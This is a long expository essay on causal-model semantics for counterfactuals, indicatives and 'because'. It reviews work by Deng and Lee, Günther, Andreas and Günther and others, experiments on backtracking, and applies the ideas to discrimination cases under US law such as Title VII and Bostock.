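Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, weight the submodels on Briggs's list by how little they disturb the original model. They measure disturbance by the number of dependencies lost, where a dependency is a pair of variables in which intervening on one would affect the other. The firing squad has five dependencies, because the captain affects both riflemen and the prisoner, and each rifleman affects the prisoner. Stopping one rifleman removes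 one dependency, and stopping both removes three. The weights are inversely proportional to these losses, so they are 3/7 each for stopping only the first rifleman and stopping only the second, and 1/7 for stopping both.

In a probabilistic version of the story, where we know only that the prisoner died, their figures give him a 59.8 per cent chance of living if we stop one rifleman and 90 per cent if we stop both. The probability that he would have lived if one or the other had not fired is therefore

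3/7 × 0.598 + 3/7 × 0.598 + 1/7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.64.

A weighted average can't fall outside the range of the figures it averages, and Rosella and Sprenger think any good method should guarantee this. Imaging, at least in the version they test, gives about 56 or 57 per cent, which is lower than the figure for stopping one rifleman alone and does look wrong. But Rosella and Sprenger's own weights don't depend on how likely each alternative was, and they change if we add more variables between the captain and the riflemen. Rosella and Sprenger also grant that experiments would be needed to show whether people judge counterfactuals this way.

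### If Nora had not been Latina

Suppose a model records Nora's group as Latina, white, Asian or Black and treats these as mutually exclusive, although a person can in fact be both Black and Latina. Under its biased rule, the committee would admit an applicant with Nora's record if she were white or Asian, and reject her if she were Latina or Black. Is it true that if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission?

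Suppose a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds under every alternative to being Latina. Then "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" is false, because the committee would have rejected her as a Black applicant. "If she had not been Latina, she would still have been denied admission" is also false, because she would have been admitted under at least one alternative. Someone could defend the committee by pointing out that the first sentence is false, but the committee rejected Nora because of a rule that counts against Latina applicants.

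If we weight the alternatives, the sentence has a probability, which is 2/3 when the weights are equal. Rosella and Sprenger's method can't distinguish between the three groups, because setting the same variable to different values disturbs the same dependencies. If nothing in the model affects Nora's group, setting it disturbs no dependencies and their formula divides by zero. Equal weights would be a natural fix.

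Lassiter's weights depend on how common each group is. Suppose 60 per cent of comparable applicants are white, 15 per cent Asian, 15 per cent Black and 10 per cent Latina. The probability is then 75/90, or 83 per cent. If instead 20 per cent were white, 10 per cent Asian, 60 per cent Black and 10 per cent Latina, it would be 30/90, or 33 per cent. The committee's rule and its treatment of Nora are the same in both pools, so the figure is a poor measure of whether the committee wronged her, even if it's a reasonable estimate of how she would have fared.

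Finally, suppose we pick one alternative arbitrarily, as Stalnaker's function does when worlds tie. The sentence is true if we pick white or Asian and false if we pick Black. The facts about the committee don't settle which to pick, so on van Fraassen's way of handling ties, the sentence is neither true nor false.

Recording only whether an applicant is Latina would give the antecedent a single intervention, but it would not solve the problem, because the equation for the committee's decision would need one outcome for "not Latina" and the rule gives two. Similarly, a unit of total cholesterol had two effects on the heart. "If Nora had been white, she would have been admitted" avoids this problem because it names a specific value, and it is true under this rule.

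## How do causal models handle indicatives and reasoning from effects to causes?

The antecedent of "If Nora had been white, she would have been admitted" specifies exactly which intervention to make, but some conditionals don't call for an intervention. If we intervene so that Oswald doesn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy lives, so the intervention can't explain why people accept "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did". People also often reason from effects to causes, which an intervention can't capture because it leaves the causes of the antecedent unchanged. To handle both, we can keep all the equations and look for other values of the exogenous variables that make the antecedent true.

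### The Oswald sentences in one model

Let O be 1 if Oswald shot Kennedy, S be 1 if someone else did, and K be 1 if Kennedy was killed. O and S are exogenous, and the only equation is K = O or S. In fact O = 1 and S = 0, so K = 1.

In 2021 Duen-Min Deng and Kok Yong Lee proposed a way to evaluate both Oswald sentences in a model like this. For the counterfactual, they intervene as usual, setting O to 0 and leaving S at 0. Nobody then kills Kennedy, so "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is false.

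For the indicative, they use an operation they call extrapolation:

1. Keep every equation, and list all the assignments of values that make the antecedent true.
2. Rank these assignments by how far they depart from the actual values, starting with the variables to which the context gives the highest priority.
3. The indicative is true if its consequent holds in every assignment that departs least. It is also true if no assignment makes the antecedent true.

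Two assignments have O = 0. In one, S stays at 0 and K changes to 0. In the other, S changes to 1 and K stays at 1. People discussing who shot Kennedy take for granted that he was killed, so K has the highest priority. The assignment that keeps K at 1 is therefore closer, and the indicative is true because S is 1 in that assignment. If S and K had equal priority, the two assignments would tie and the indicative would be false.

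### When do the two operations agree?

Deng and Lee also prove a theorem about when an indicative and the matching counterfactual have the same truth value. Suppose the equations allow the antecedent to be true. The two conditionals then agree if we can find a set of background variables that meets three conditions:

- Neither the antecedent nor any of its causes affects the background variables, and none of them is a cause of the antecedent.
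- Every causal route to the consequent passes through the antecedent or a background variable.
- The background variables have higher priority than the antecedent, its causes, and everything that those causes affect.

The antecedent and the background variables together determine the consequent. Changing the antecedent's causes can't affect the background variables, so the consequent is the same whether we revise those causes or cut the antecedent off from them.

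Suppose you bet tails on a coin that landed heads. How the coin landed is a background variable. Someone who knows that it landed heads, but not how you bet, will give this fact priority and accept "if you bet heads, you won". The counterfactual "if you had bet heads, you would have won" is also true. Before the toss, nobody can give priority to how the coin lands. Among the assignments where you bet heads, there is one where the coin still lands heads and you win, and another where you still lose because it lands tails. Neither is closer, so "if you bet heads, you will win" is false.

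The theorem also explains why the Oswald sentences differ. S would be the background variable there, but we give priority to K. A detective who was certain that nobody else fired would give S priority, so she should reject the indicative as well as the counterfactual and conclude that if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, nobody did.

### Filtering by what we know

In *Indicative Conditionals as Epistemic Filter Conditionals*, Liang and Wang (2022) accept Deng and Lee's rule for counterfactuals but object to extrapolation, partly because it requires too many comparisons. If the antecedent leaves n two-valued exogenous variables open, there are 2ⁿ assignments to rank. Liang and Wang add to the story a second gunman who changed his mind and two cooks who were making Kennedy's dinner. Supposing that Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then leaves eight assignments to rank.

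Liang and Wang also think the ranking is ad hoc. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, Mary still cooked for him" seems true, but Mary doesn't cook in four of the eight assignments. They see no reason to rank those four lower, except that we want the sentence to be true. This objection is too harsh, because extrapolation already favours actual values. If Kennedy's death has the highest priority and everything else is equal, the closest assignment is the one where John shoots and both women cook, since it departs from the facts only where it must. The objection is stronger against giving Kennedy's death the highest priority, because Deng and Lee say little about how a context determines priorities.

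Their last objection concerns antecedents that the equations rule out. Suppose John had orders to shoot if Oswald didn't. Kennedy then dies whatever Oswald does, so no assignment that satisfies the equations has him eating dinner. On Deng and Lee's rule, every indicative that begins "if Kennedy ate dinner that night" is therefore true, including "if Kennedy ate dinner that night, the cooks were miserable", even though the cooks are always happy when he eats.

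Liang and Wang instead propose an "epistemic filter", which leaves open the values of the exogenous variables that the speaker doesn't know. An indicative A → C is then true if C holds for every setting of those variables that is consistent with the equations, A, and the facts that the context holds fixed. In other words, Adams's conditional probability P(C|A) must be 1 given those facts. If the equations rule out A, we intervene to make it true, as for a counterfactual.

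For the Oswald indicative, we leave O and S blank and hold K fixed at 1. If we suppose that O is 0, the equation gives S = 1, so the sentence is true. If we know the values of O and S, we first erase them, because they are causes of the fact we hold fixed. In the story about the cooks, the detective knows that Mary and Jane cooked, so we need to check only four combinations of values for Oswald and John.

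This is simpler than ranking assignments, but we still need to know which facts the context holds fixed. Liang and Wang don't offer a rule for deciding this either, and they call the problem probably the most notorious in logic and the philosophy of language.

One of Deng and Lee's examples raises a different difficulty. Low pressure brings a rainstorm, any other pressure brings a sandstorm, and either storm comes with a black cloud. The pressure is low. "If a rainstorm isn't approaching, I'll see a black cloud" is true, because there must then be a sandstorm. To evaluate "if a rainstorm had not been approaching, I would have seen a black cloud", Deng and Lee remove the rainstorm but leave the pressure low. Low pressure doesn't bring a sandstorm, so there is no cloud and the counterfactual is false. Liang and Wang accept this verdict for the sake of argument but say they lack a strong intuition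 about it. Many people would presumably reason that there would have been a sandstorm instead. If they are right, some counterfactuals need the treatment that Deng and Lee reserve for indicatives.

### King Ludwig's flag

Angelika Kratzer gives a clearer case. King Ludwig of Bavaria likes to spend his weekends at Leoni Castle. Whenever he is there, the flag is up and the lights are on. You see that the lights are on but the flag is down. It seems reasonable to say, "If the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle."

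Raising the flag wouldn't bring the King to the castle, so evaluating this conditional by intervention wrongly makes it false. In *Causal and Evidential Conditionals*, Günther (2022) distinguishes two readings. The conditional is false on the causal reading, that the flag's being up would have caused the King to be there, but true on the evidential reading, that it would have been evidence he was there.

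To define both readings, Günther represents what a person believes by a causal model and a set of worlds, where a world is just an assignment of values to the model's variables. The person believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. Two rules determine plausibility:

1. The more facts a world gets right, out of those the person is certain of, the more plausible it is.
2. If two worlds tie on the first rule, the one that satisfies more of the equations is more plausible.

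Certainty about particular facts therefore outranks beliefs about causes. The definitions are as follows:

- A causal conditional is true at a world if C is true there after an intervention that makes A true.
- An evidential conditional is true if C is true in all the most plausible worlds where A is true.

A person should believe a conditional if it is true at every world that they find most plausible.

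Let K now be 1 if the King is in the castle, F be 1 if the flag is up, and L be 1 if the lights are on. The equations are F = K and L = K. You are certain that F = 0 and L = 1, so the equations can't both hold. Exactly one fails whether the King is in or away, so both possibilities are equally plausible. If he is away and we intervene to raise the flag, he is still away, so you should not believe the causal conditional.

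For the evidential conditional, we compare the four worlds where the flag is up:

| King | Lights | Keeps your certainty about the lights? | Equations satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | On | Yes | 2 |
| Away | On | Yes | 0 |
| In | Off | No | 1 |
| Away | Off | No | 1 |

The world where the King is in and the lights are on is the most plausible, so we should believe the evidential conditional. This also answers Kratzer's question of why we don't imagine instead that the lights are off and the King is away. That would require us to reject something we can see and also violate an equation.

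### Two snack bars

Günther applies the same definitions to an example from Sven Ove Hansson. One Sunday night you approach a town with exactly two snack bars, A and B, and meet a man eating a hamburger. You conclude that if A is closed, B is open. You then enter the town and see that A is open, and it now seems wrong to say, "If A were closed, B would be open."

The man has a hamburger if and only if at least one of the two snack bars, A and B, is open. Before you reach the town, you are certain only that he has a hamburger. In the most plausible worlds where A is closed, he still has it and the equation relating the hamburger to the snack bars still holds, so B is open. The evidential conditional "if A is closed, B is open" is therefore true.

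Once you have seen that A is open, the most plausible worlds include one where B is open and one where B is closed. In the world where B is closed, intervening to close A leaves B closed. So you wouldn't be justified in believing the causal conditional.

On Günther's definitions, however, the evidential conditional is still true after you have seen that A is open. If we suppose that A is closed, we give up that observation but keep the evidence of the hamburger, so B must be open. His account therefore gives "if snack bar A were closed, snack bar B would be open" a true reading as well as a false one. It doesn't explain why people hear the evidential reading in the flag sentence and the causal reading in the snack bar sentence. The evidential reading may become easier to hear if we say that B "would have to be" open.

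Writers on conditionals often treat indicatives as being about evidence and counterfactuals as being about how the world works. Günther thinks that this is a mistake, because both readings occur in both grammatical forms. Two of his examples concern a man at a job interview whose expression afterwards depends on how it went:

| | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Indicative | If the interview goes well, he will come out smiling. | If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did. |
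| Counterfactual | If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have. | If he had come out smiling, the interview would have gone well. |

The causal counterfactual about Oswald is false, but it still belongs in that cell because we judge it by what his not shooting would have caused. Schulz considered evidential readings of counterfactuals marginal, but the sentences about the flag and the smile suggest that they are more common, at least when someone is working out what a visible sign would have meant.

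Günther refines the account for people who aren't certain of anything. Suppose you are fairly sure that Kennedy was shot, and less sure that Oswald shot him. If no belief counts as certain, the world where nobody shot Kennedy is as plausible as any other that fits the equation, and you can't infer that someone else shot him if Oswald didn't. The refinement therefore replaces the facts you are certain of with those you are most certain of, provided you are at least quite certain of them. The fact that Kennedy was shot then has priority again, so you should accept the indicative.

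### Changing the causes instead

The sentence about the smile is a backtracking counterfactual because it goes from an effect to its cause. In 2005 Eric Hiddleston proposed a rule for counterfactuals that allows backtracking and never violates a causal law. A "break" is a variable that changes although the variables that promote it do not. The rule requires as few breaks as possible, occurring as late as the laws allow.

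One of Hiddleston's examples is a ceremonial cannon. Lighting the fuse has a 95 per cent chance of setting off an explosion, which always causes a flash and a bang. Suppose the cannon has gone off. If there had been no flash, there would have been no explosion, and so no bang either. But someone would still have lit the fuse, because a lit fuse sometimes fails, so we trace the change back only as far as the explosion.

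In the firing squad, the riflemen always obey, so if we backtrack from the first rifleman not firing, we must conclude that the captain did not signal. The second rifleman would then not have fired either, and the prisoner would have lived. If we instead intervene on the first rifleman, the prisoner would still have died, so backtracking can change the answer even when the counterfactual is about an effect.

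Vandenburgh objects to Hiddleston's use of chance. Suppose nobody has lit the fuse. On Hiddleston's rule, "if someone had lit the fuse, the cannon would have gone off" is false, because the cannon has a 5 per cent chance of failing. Vandenburgh replaces the chance with an exogenous variable for a hidden fault, which makes the sentence true in the 95 per cent of cases without a fault. This seems closer to how people talk, but it brings back the hidden variables that Dawid objected to.

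### One counterfactual, two answers

Lee (2017), in *Hiddleston’s Causal Modeling Semantics and the Distinction between Forward-Tracking and Backtracking Counterfactuals*, argues that no single rule is enough. Jim is standing at the top of a high cliff with no safety net below. If he had jumped, would he have died? It is natural to say yes, because nobody survives such a fall. It is also natural to say no, because Jim is rational and would have jumped only if there had been a net. Lee's model has two equations:

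- Jump = Net or not Rational
- Death = Jump and not Net

If we intervene to make Jim jump, there is still no net, so he dies. Extrapolation instead keeps the equations, under which he jumps only if there is a net or he isn't rational. In this context, it adds a net and leaves him rational, so he lives. Lee concludes that "if Jim had jumped, he would have died" is ambiguous, with one reading for each operation.

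Hiddleston gets both answers from one rule by letting the context determine which break is relevant. If the break is in Jim's rationality, he jumps without a net and dies, and if it is in whether there is a net, he lives. Lee replies with a case where the only thing to change is a demon's choice either to install a net or to make Jim rational. Jim can jump without breaking an equation only if the demon installs the net, so Hiddleston's rule allows only the answer that he would have lived. But "he would have died" still has a true reading.

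Lee's other counterexample is a missile that takes off only if two assistants each enter a passcode. The captain has hypnotised himself so that he can give a passcode to only one of them. "If the missile had taken off, it would have destroyed a city" is true, but the equations rule out a launch. Hiddleston counts conditionals as trivially true when the equations rule out their antecedents, so he must also count "if the missile had taken off, it would have left the city unharmed" as true. Intervening on the launch makes the first conditional true and the second false, as it should.

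Vandenburgh thinks one operation is enough if the model includes exogenous variables that can override the usual causes. If the launch has such a variable, the missile can take off without violating any equation. The conditional "if the first rifleman had not fired, the captain would not have signalled" is false in a model with such a variable for the rifleman and true in a model without one. Vandenburgh therefore attributes the two readings to different models rather than different operations.

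This also explains why backtracking is sometimes a mistake. A central banker might reason that if she cut interest rates, the economy would be as it usually is when the bank cuts rates. She would be confusing a correlation with an effect of her decision. A model that includes a monetary policy shock rules out the inference.

Vandenburgh's treatment of a case like Jim's is less convincing. Smith steps back from the edge of a roof, and his friend Beth says that if he had jumped, he would have lived. Vandenburgh gives Beth a model in which something like a net is probably there already. But in the version Khoo discusses in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited*, there is only concrete below Smith. Beth could know this and still say that there would have been a net if he had jumped.

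On Khoo's own theory, a counterfactual is about a restricted set of the possible histories that branch from a past time set by the context. If that time is just before Smith would have jumped, it is too late to put up a net, and he dies. If it is earlier, someone could still have put up a net, and the histories with a net may be the only ones in which a man like Smith jumps.

### How far back should the change go?

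If we keep all the equations, there are usually several ways to make the antecedent true. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, assign probabilities to them. Their example has three exogenous variables, a, b and c, and three equations:

- X = a
- Y = X + b
- Z = X + Y + c

We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so a = 1, b = 1 and c = −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3? If we intervene on Y, X stays at 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. If we backtrack, X + b must equal 3, and there are infinitely many ways to arrange this. Three of them are:

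| What changes | X | b | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only a, and so X | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Changing only b gives the same answer as the intervention, but the other two changes do not. To weigh them, we need to know how likely each exogenous variable is to take another value, given its actual one. Suppose these probabilities follow normal distributions centred on the actual values, and let r be the variance for a divided by the variance for b. The expected value of Z is then

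3 + r/(1 + r).

If a and b are equally free to vary, r is 1 and the answer is 3.5. The answer is close to 3 if a varies much less than b, and close to 4 if b varies much less than a.

The general procedure resembles Pearl's. We first condition on what happened and the antecedent, which gives joint probabilities for the actual and counterfactual values of the exogenous variables. We then ignore the actual values and use the counterfactual ones to solve the original equations. If the equations rule out the antecedent, the procedure gives no answer. Fisher combines the two approaches by backtracking where possible and intervening only where necessary.

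We can't infer the direction of causation from backtracking counterfactuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models give the same backtracking counterfactuals if their equations have the same solution for every assignment to the exogenous variables. The two earlier models of the firing squad, where the second rifleman either obeys the captain or copies the first rifleman, meet this condition. If we backtrack from the first rifleman not firing, the prisoner lives in both models.

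Von Kügelgen and colleagues think backtracking and interventions suit different questions, so they don't want to replace interventions. Backtracking is useful for diagnosis, where we ask what must have been different earlier. They also cite the philosopher Julian Reiss, who argues that historians' counterfactuals backtrack because historians look for likely changes in earlier conditions that would have led to the antecedent. But a complaint of discrimination concerns the effects of someone's race or sex, so it needs counterfactuals that can distinguish an effect from a correlation.

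### When do people backtrack?

Psychologists have tested this with devices that work like the firing squad. A first component sets off two middle components, and either one sets off the last. In a 2005 study, Steven Sloman and David Lagnado asked what would have happened if one of the middle events had not occurred. About 80 per cent of participants said the last event would still have occurred, and 79 per cent said the same of the first, as if they had imagined an intervention. But Lance Rips and Brian Edwards later found that almost everyone backtracked. People backtracked less when asked about a component that had "failed" than about one that had "not operated", probably because "failed" suggests a local fault.

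In *Back on track*, Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado suspected that the two studies' results differed because of the order of the questions. Sloman and Lagnado had asked about the last event before the first, while Rips and Edwards had let people choose the order, and people generally started with the first component. To test this, Gerstenberg and colleagues first repeated Rips and Edwards's experiment with 40 people and got very similar results. For a device that needed both middle components to set off the last one, 24 people backtracked and 8 answered as if they had intervened.

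They then fixed the order of the questions for 320 new participants, each of whom saw one device. The devices differed in whether the last component needed one or both of the middle ones, and in whether everything or nothing was running. Everyone had to imagine one middle component in the opposite state. Half answered questions about the first component, then the other middle one, then the last, and the other half answered in the reverse order.

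| Order of questions | Backtracked | Answered as if intervening | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component to last | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| Last component to first | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Starting with the cause more than doubled the number of participants who backtracked, but about half of each group fitted neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people work through a device one component at a time. Someone who has just said that the last component would still have run must assume that the other middle component would have run, which gives them a reason to say that the first would have run too.

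Navarre, Quillien and colleagues, in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026), fitted four models to these data. The models either backtracked or intervened, and either carried earlier answers forward or ignored them. Navarre and colleagues tested each model on conditions that they had left out when fitting it:

| Model | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Backtracks, carries answers forward | 64.6 |
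| Intervenes, carries answers forward | 72.2 |
| Backtracks, ignores earlier answers | 75.4 |
| Intervenes, ignores earlier answers | 77.2 |
| Random guessing | 83.2 |

In the best model, people carry an earlier answer forward about two thirds of the time. Allowing for this improves the predictions at least as much as allowing for backtracking does.

Navarre and colleagues conclude that people always backtrack, but often only to a cause they weren't asked about. Someone who says that the captain would still have signalled may be supposing that the rifleman ignored him. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because a person who imagines an intervention on the rifleman will give the same answer about the captain.

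### A set of admission records

Suppose a file contains the records of 100 women who applied to a college. The college ignores ethnicity and admits an applicant if and only if she has taken a certain mathematics course. Half of the women went to East School, which doesn't offer the course, and half went to West School, where everyone takes it.

| School | Latina | Not Latina | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
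| East | 45 | 5 | All denied |
| West | 5 | 45 | All admitted |

You draw a record at random with its contents covered. Of the 50 women who aren't Latina, 45 were admitted, so you can be 90 per cent confident that if this applicant isn't Latina, she was admitted.

You then uncover the record and find that it is Nora's. She is Latina, she went to East School, and the college denied her admission. We assume that her ethnicity had no influence on which school she went to. If we intervene on her ethnicity, she still went to East School and didn't take the course, so the college still turns her down. The counterfactual "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" is therefore false, although the file gave good support to the indicative.

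Someone could still read the counterfactual evidentially. If all we knew about Nora was that she was Latina and the college had denied her admission, we might infer that she would probably have gone to West School and been admitted had she not been Latina. That inference would be reasonable, but it would not show that the college treated her differently because she was Latina.

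## Can the Ramsey test be run on a causal model to say what happened because of what?

People who complain of discrimination usually claim that somebody treated them badly because of their race or sex. One way to check is to ask whether the decision would have been different if they had been of a different race or sex, but this gives the wrong answer when there were two reasons for the decision and either would have been enough.

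Suppose an employer rejects anyone who is a woman or over 50, and Joan, a 55-year-old woman, applies. "If Joan had not been a woman, the employer would not have rejected her" is false, because it would have rejected her for her age. "If Joan had been 40, the employer would not have rejected her" is also false, because it would have rejected her for being a woman. Yet it would be strange to conclude that neither her sex nor her age had anything to do with her rejection. Under Holger Andreas and Mario Günther's strengthened Ramsey test, the employer rejected her both because she is a woman and because she is over 50.

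### Suspending judgement first

On Stalnaker's and Gärdenfors's versions of the Ramsey test, we accept "if A, C" whenever we already believe both A and C. Andreas and Günther (2018), in *On the Ramsey Test Analysis of ‘Because’*, point out that anyone who knows a little geography must then accept "if Munich is in Germany, Lund is in Sweden". The problem is worse for "because", which Ramsey thought was just a variant of "if" for cases where we know that the antecedent is true. If he was right, we would have to say that Lund is in Sweden because Munich is in Germany, and vice versa.

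The strengthened test, A ≫ C, adds a step at the beginning:

1. Suspend judgement about A and C.
2. Suppose A.
3. See whether C follows from A and your remaining beliefs.

We should accept "C because A" if we believe both A and C, and A ≫ C. This conditional holds if, after suspending judgement about both A and C, we can infer C with the help of supposing A. We have to suspend judgement about A as well as C, since supposing something we still believe would add nothing. For example, we believe that Munich is in Germany and that Lund is in Sweden. Once we suspend judgement about both, supposing that Munich is in Germany doesn't help us infer that Lund is in Sweden, so the conditional fails.

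Say we believe that there is a tower, that the sun is shining, that there is a shadow, and that a tower in sunshine casts a shadow. We suspend judgement about the tower and the shadow but keep the other two beliefs. If we then suppose that there is a tower, we can infer the shadow. If we instead suppose that there is a shadow, we can't infer the tower, because something else may have cast the shadow. So there is a shadow because there is a tower, but not the other way round.

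This works only if we restrict the test to a person's explicit beliefs. "There is a tower" logically implies "either there is no shadow or there is a tower." If we kept this consequence after giving up our belief in the tower, we could infer the tower from the shadow after all.

### Leaving values open in a model

In an ordinary causal model, each context gives every variable a value, so nothing is uncertain. *A Ramsey Test Analysis of Causation for Causal Models* (Andreas and Günther, 2021) therefore introduces agnostic models, in which some variables keep their actual values and the others can take any values that the equations allow. A sentence is true in an agnostic model if it is true for every combination of values that the equations allow the other variables to take.

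When A and C are both true, we evaluate A ≫ C as follows, as Günther explains in *Learning, Conditionals, Causation* (2018):

1. Keep as many actual facts as possible without settling that "A or C" is true. To keep a fact, replace that variable's equation with its actual value, as in an intervention. Leave all other values open, including those of exogenous variables.
2. If there are several largest sets of facts that we could keep, keep only the facts that belong to all of them.
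3. Intervene to make A true.
4. A ≫ C holds if C is now true however we fill in the open values.

A is then an actual cause of C, meaning a cause on this particular occasion, if both are true and A ≫ C.

In Joan's case, let W be 1 if the applicant is a woman, O be 1 if the applicant is over 50, and R be 1 if the employer rejects the applicant. The only equation is R = W or O, and all three variables are actually 1. To test whether her sex was a cause, we suspend judgement about W and R. We can't keep the fact that she is over 50, because R would then have to be 1 whatever her sex. So we suspend judgement about O too, which leaves the applicant's sex and age open. We then set W to 1. R is now 1 whether or not the applicant is over 50, so the employer rejected Joan because she is a woman. The same steps with O in place of W show that it also rejected her because she is over 50.

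Philosophers call such cases overdetermination, and not all of them think that common sense gives a clear answer. Lewis thought it clear only that the two candidates have equal claims to be causes, so either both count or neither does, and he was willing to let the best overall theory decide. *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* discusses two people who each throw a rock at a window hard enough to break it. Either could truthfully tell a court that her throw made no difference, but Andreas and Günther think we should hold both responsible. The same goes for Joan's case, since an employer shouldn't be able to defend one bad reason by citing another.

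Now suppose that the employer rejects only women over 50, so that R = W and O. When we suspend judgement about W and R, we can keep the fact that Joan is over 50, because the employer doesn't reject men of that age. If we then set W to 1, R must be 1, so Joan's sex is again a cause, and so is her age. We have to keep as many facts as possible because we can't infer the rejection from her sex alone.

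Facts that play no part in the decision fail the test. If Joan is left-handed, supposing that she is does not settle whether the employer rejects her. "She is a woman and left-handed" would pass, because her being a woman is enough for the rejection. To exclude such cases, Günther describes an optional extra condition that every part of a cause must itself be a cause.

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of causation, which holds other variables fixed and asks whether C would have been false without A, gives different results. So does Halpern's revision of 2015, which holds them only at their actual values. Günther compares the definitions using two arsonists who drop matches in a forest, and the results carry over to Joan:

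| Employer rejects | Possible cause | Halpern and Pearl | Halpern's revision | Strengthened test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who is a woman or over 50 | Being a woman | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anyone who is a woman or over 50 | Being a woman and over 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only women over 50 | Being a woman | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only women over 50 | Being a woman and over 50 | No | No | Yes |

Halpern calls Joan's sex "part of a cause" under the first rule. Günther finds this unconvincing, but their dispute is partly about wording, since a court could treat parts of causes the same way it treats causes.

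Raidl and Rott (2023) disagree more deeply in *Towards a logic for 'because'*. They also start from the Ramsey test but require the antecedent to make a difference: we must accept C when we suppose A, but not when we suppose that A is false. If we suppose Joan is not a woman, we still believe that she is 55 and that the employer rejected her. So on their approach, it is false that the employer rejected her because she is a woman.

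### Same rule, different reasons

Two employers can reject the same people for different reasons. Suppose a firm first screens out all women and then anyone left who is over 50. It rejects Joan at the first stage, so nobody looks at her age.

To test whether her age was a cause, we suspend judgement about her age and the rejection, but keep the fact that the firm did not screen her out for age. If we then suppose that she is over 50, it doesn't follow that the firm rejects her, because we have left it open whether she is a woman. So her age was not a cause, but her sex was, because a woman never gets past the first stage. Andreas and Günther treat a standard example in the same way. Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's would have, so the bottle shattered because of her throw and not his.

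The test does worse if women's applications go to one committee and men's to another, and both committees reject everybody. Joan's sex determines which committee rejects her, but it seems wrong to say that she failed to get the job because she is a woman. By the definition for causal models, her sex is still a cause. We can hold fixed that the men's committee did not reject her, which leaves open that she is a man whom nobody rejects. If we then suppose that she is a woman, the women's committee rejects her.

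Andreas and Günther (2019), in *Causation in terms of production*, give a theory that would exclude this, because it requires that the absence of the supposed cause would not also produce the effect. With the two committees, being a man would also lead to rejection, so Joan's sex is not a cause. With the original employer, we can't infer that a man would be rejected once we suspend judgement about age, so her sex still counts as a cause. The theory uses beliefs rather than causal models, and it also requires causes to come before their effects. The definition for causal models is simpler, but it lacks the condition about absence.

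### But-for causes and motivating factors

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to refuse to hire someone "because of" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that this protects gay and transgender employees. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, it fires him because of his sex.

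The Court interpreted "because of" using a but-for test, under which sex is a cause of a decision if the decision would not have been made had the person's sex been different. To apply the test, the Court wrote, we "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It added that a decision can have several but-for causes, and gave the example of a car accident that happened both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. But that accident needed both mistakes. In Joan's case, changing only her sex or only her age doesn't change the outcome, so neither is a but-for cause.

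Four justices had objected to this consequence in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). They wrote that if two forces move an object, and either would have moved it alone, it can't be right that neither caused the movement. American tort law has an exception for similar cases, such as when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed. *Bostock* does not settle whether Title VII has such an exception.

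In 1991 Congress amended Title VII so that an applicant can also win by showing that sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even if the employer had other motives. Joan can show this easily, because the employer's rule mentions women. But if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award her damages or order it to hire her. The court can still declare that the employer broke the law, forbid it to do so again, and make it pay some of her legal costs. To use this defence, Joan's employer would have to rely on its rule against people over 50, which is also discriminatory.

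Joan's age claim is harder because it falls under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), the Court held that this statute requires but-for causation and has no motivating-factor alternative. On a strict reading, Joan loses her age claim because the employer also discriminates against women.

The motivating-factor standard gives the same answer as the strengthened test about Joan's sex, but their answers can differ in other cases. Suppose instead that an employer gives applicants three penalty points for being over 50 and one for being a woman, and rejects anyone with three or more. Joan's sex then counts against her, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for her rejection.

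| Procedure | Sex a but-for cause? | Sex a cause by the strengthened test for causal models? | Sex a motivating factor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects anyone who is a woman or over 50 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects only women over 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty points | No | No | Arguably yes |
| Two committees that reject everybody | No | Yes | Probably not |

The difference arises because the statute concerns what motivated the employer, while the strengthened test concerns what follows from the equations. If the equations leave out how the employer reached its decision, we may not be able to infer its motives from them.

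### Beckers on difference-making

Andreas and Günther have proposed several theories of causation, and an objection to one need not apply to the others. These are the main versions that use causal models:

| Version | What we do after leaving the cause and effect open |
|---|---|
| Ramsey-test version (2021) | Suppose that the cause happens, and see whether the effect follows |
| Difference-making version (2021) | Suppose that the cause does not happen, and see whether the effect fails to happen |
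| Factual version (2024) | Suppose that the cause happens, with a limit on which other facts we may give up |

Andreas and Günther (2021), in *Difference-Making Causation*, say that one event causes another if the first makes a difference to the second in some model that leaves both open. Beckers (2025), in *What Does It Take To Make A Difference*, shows that this definition allows an event to cause something that does not depend on it at all.

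The firm that screens applicants in two stages illustrates the problem. If we keep only the fact that it did not screen Joan out for age, and suppose that she is not a woman, she passes the first stage and the firm checks her age. Since it does not screen her out for age, she can't be over 50, so the firm does not reject her. Her sex therefore counts as a cause of her rejection, as it should. But we had left her age open and also inferred that she would not be over 50, so by the same definition Joan is over 50 because she is a woman. In Beckers's own example, the one with the rocks, Suzy's throw counts as a cause of Billy's.

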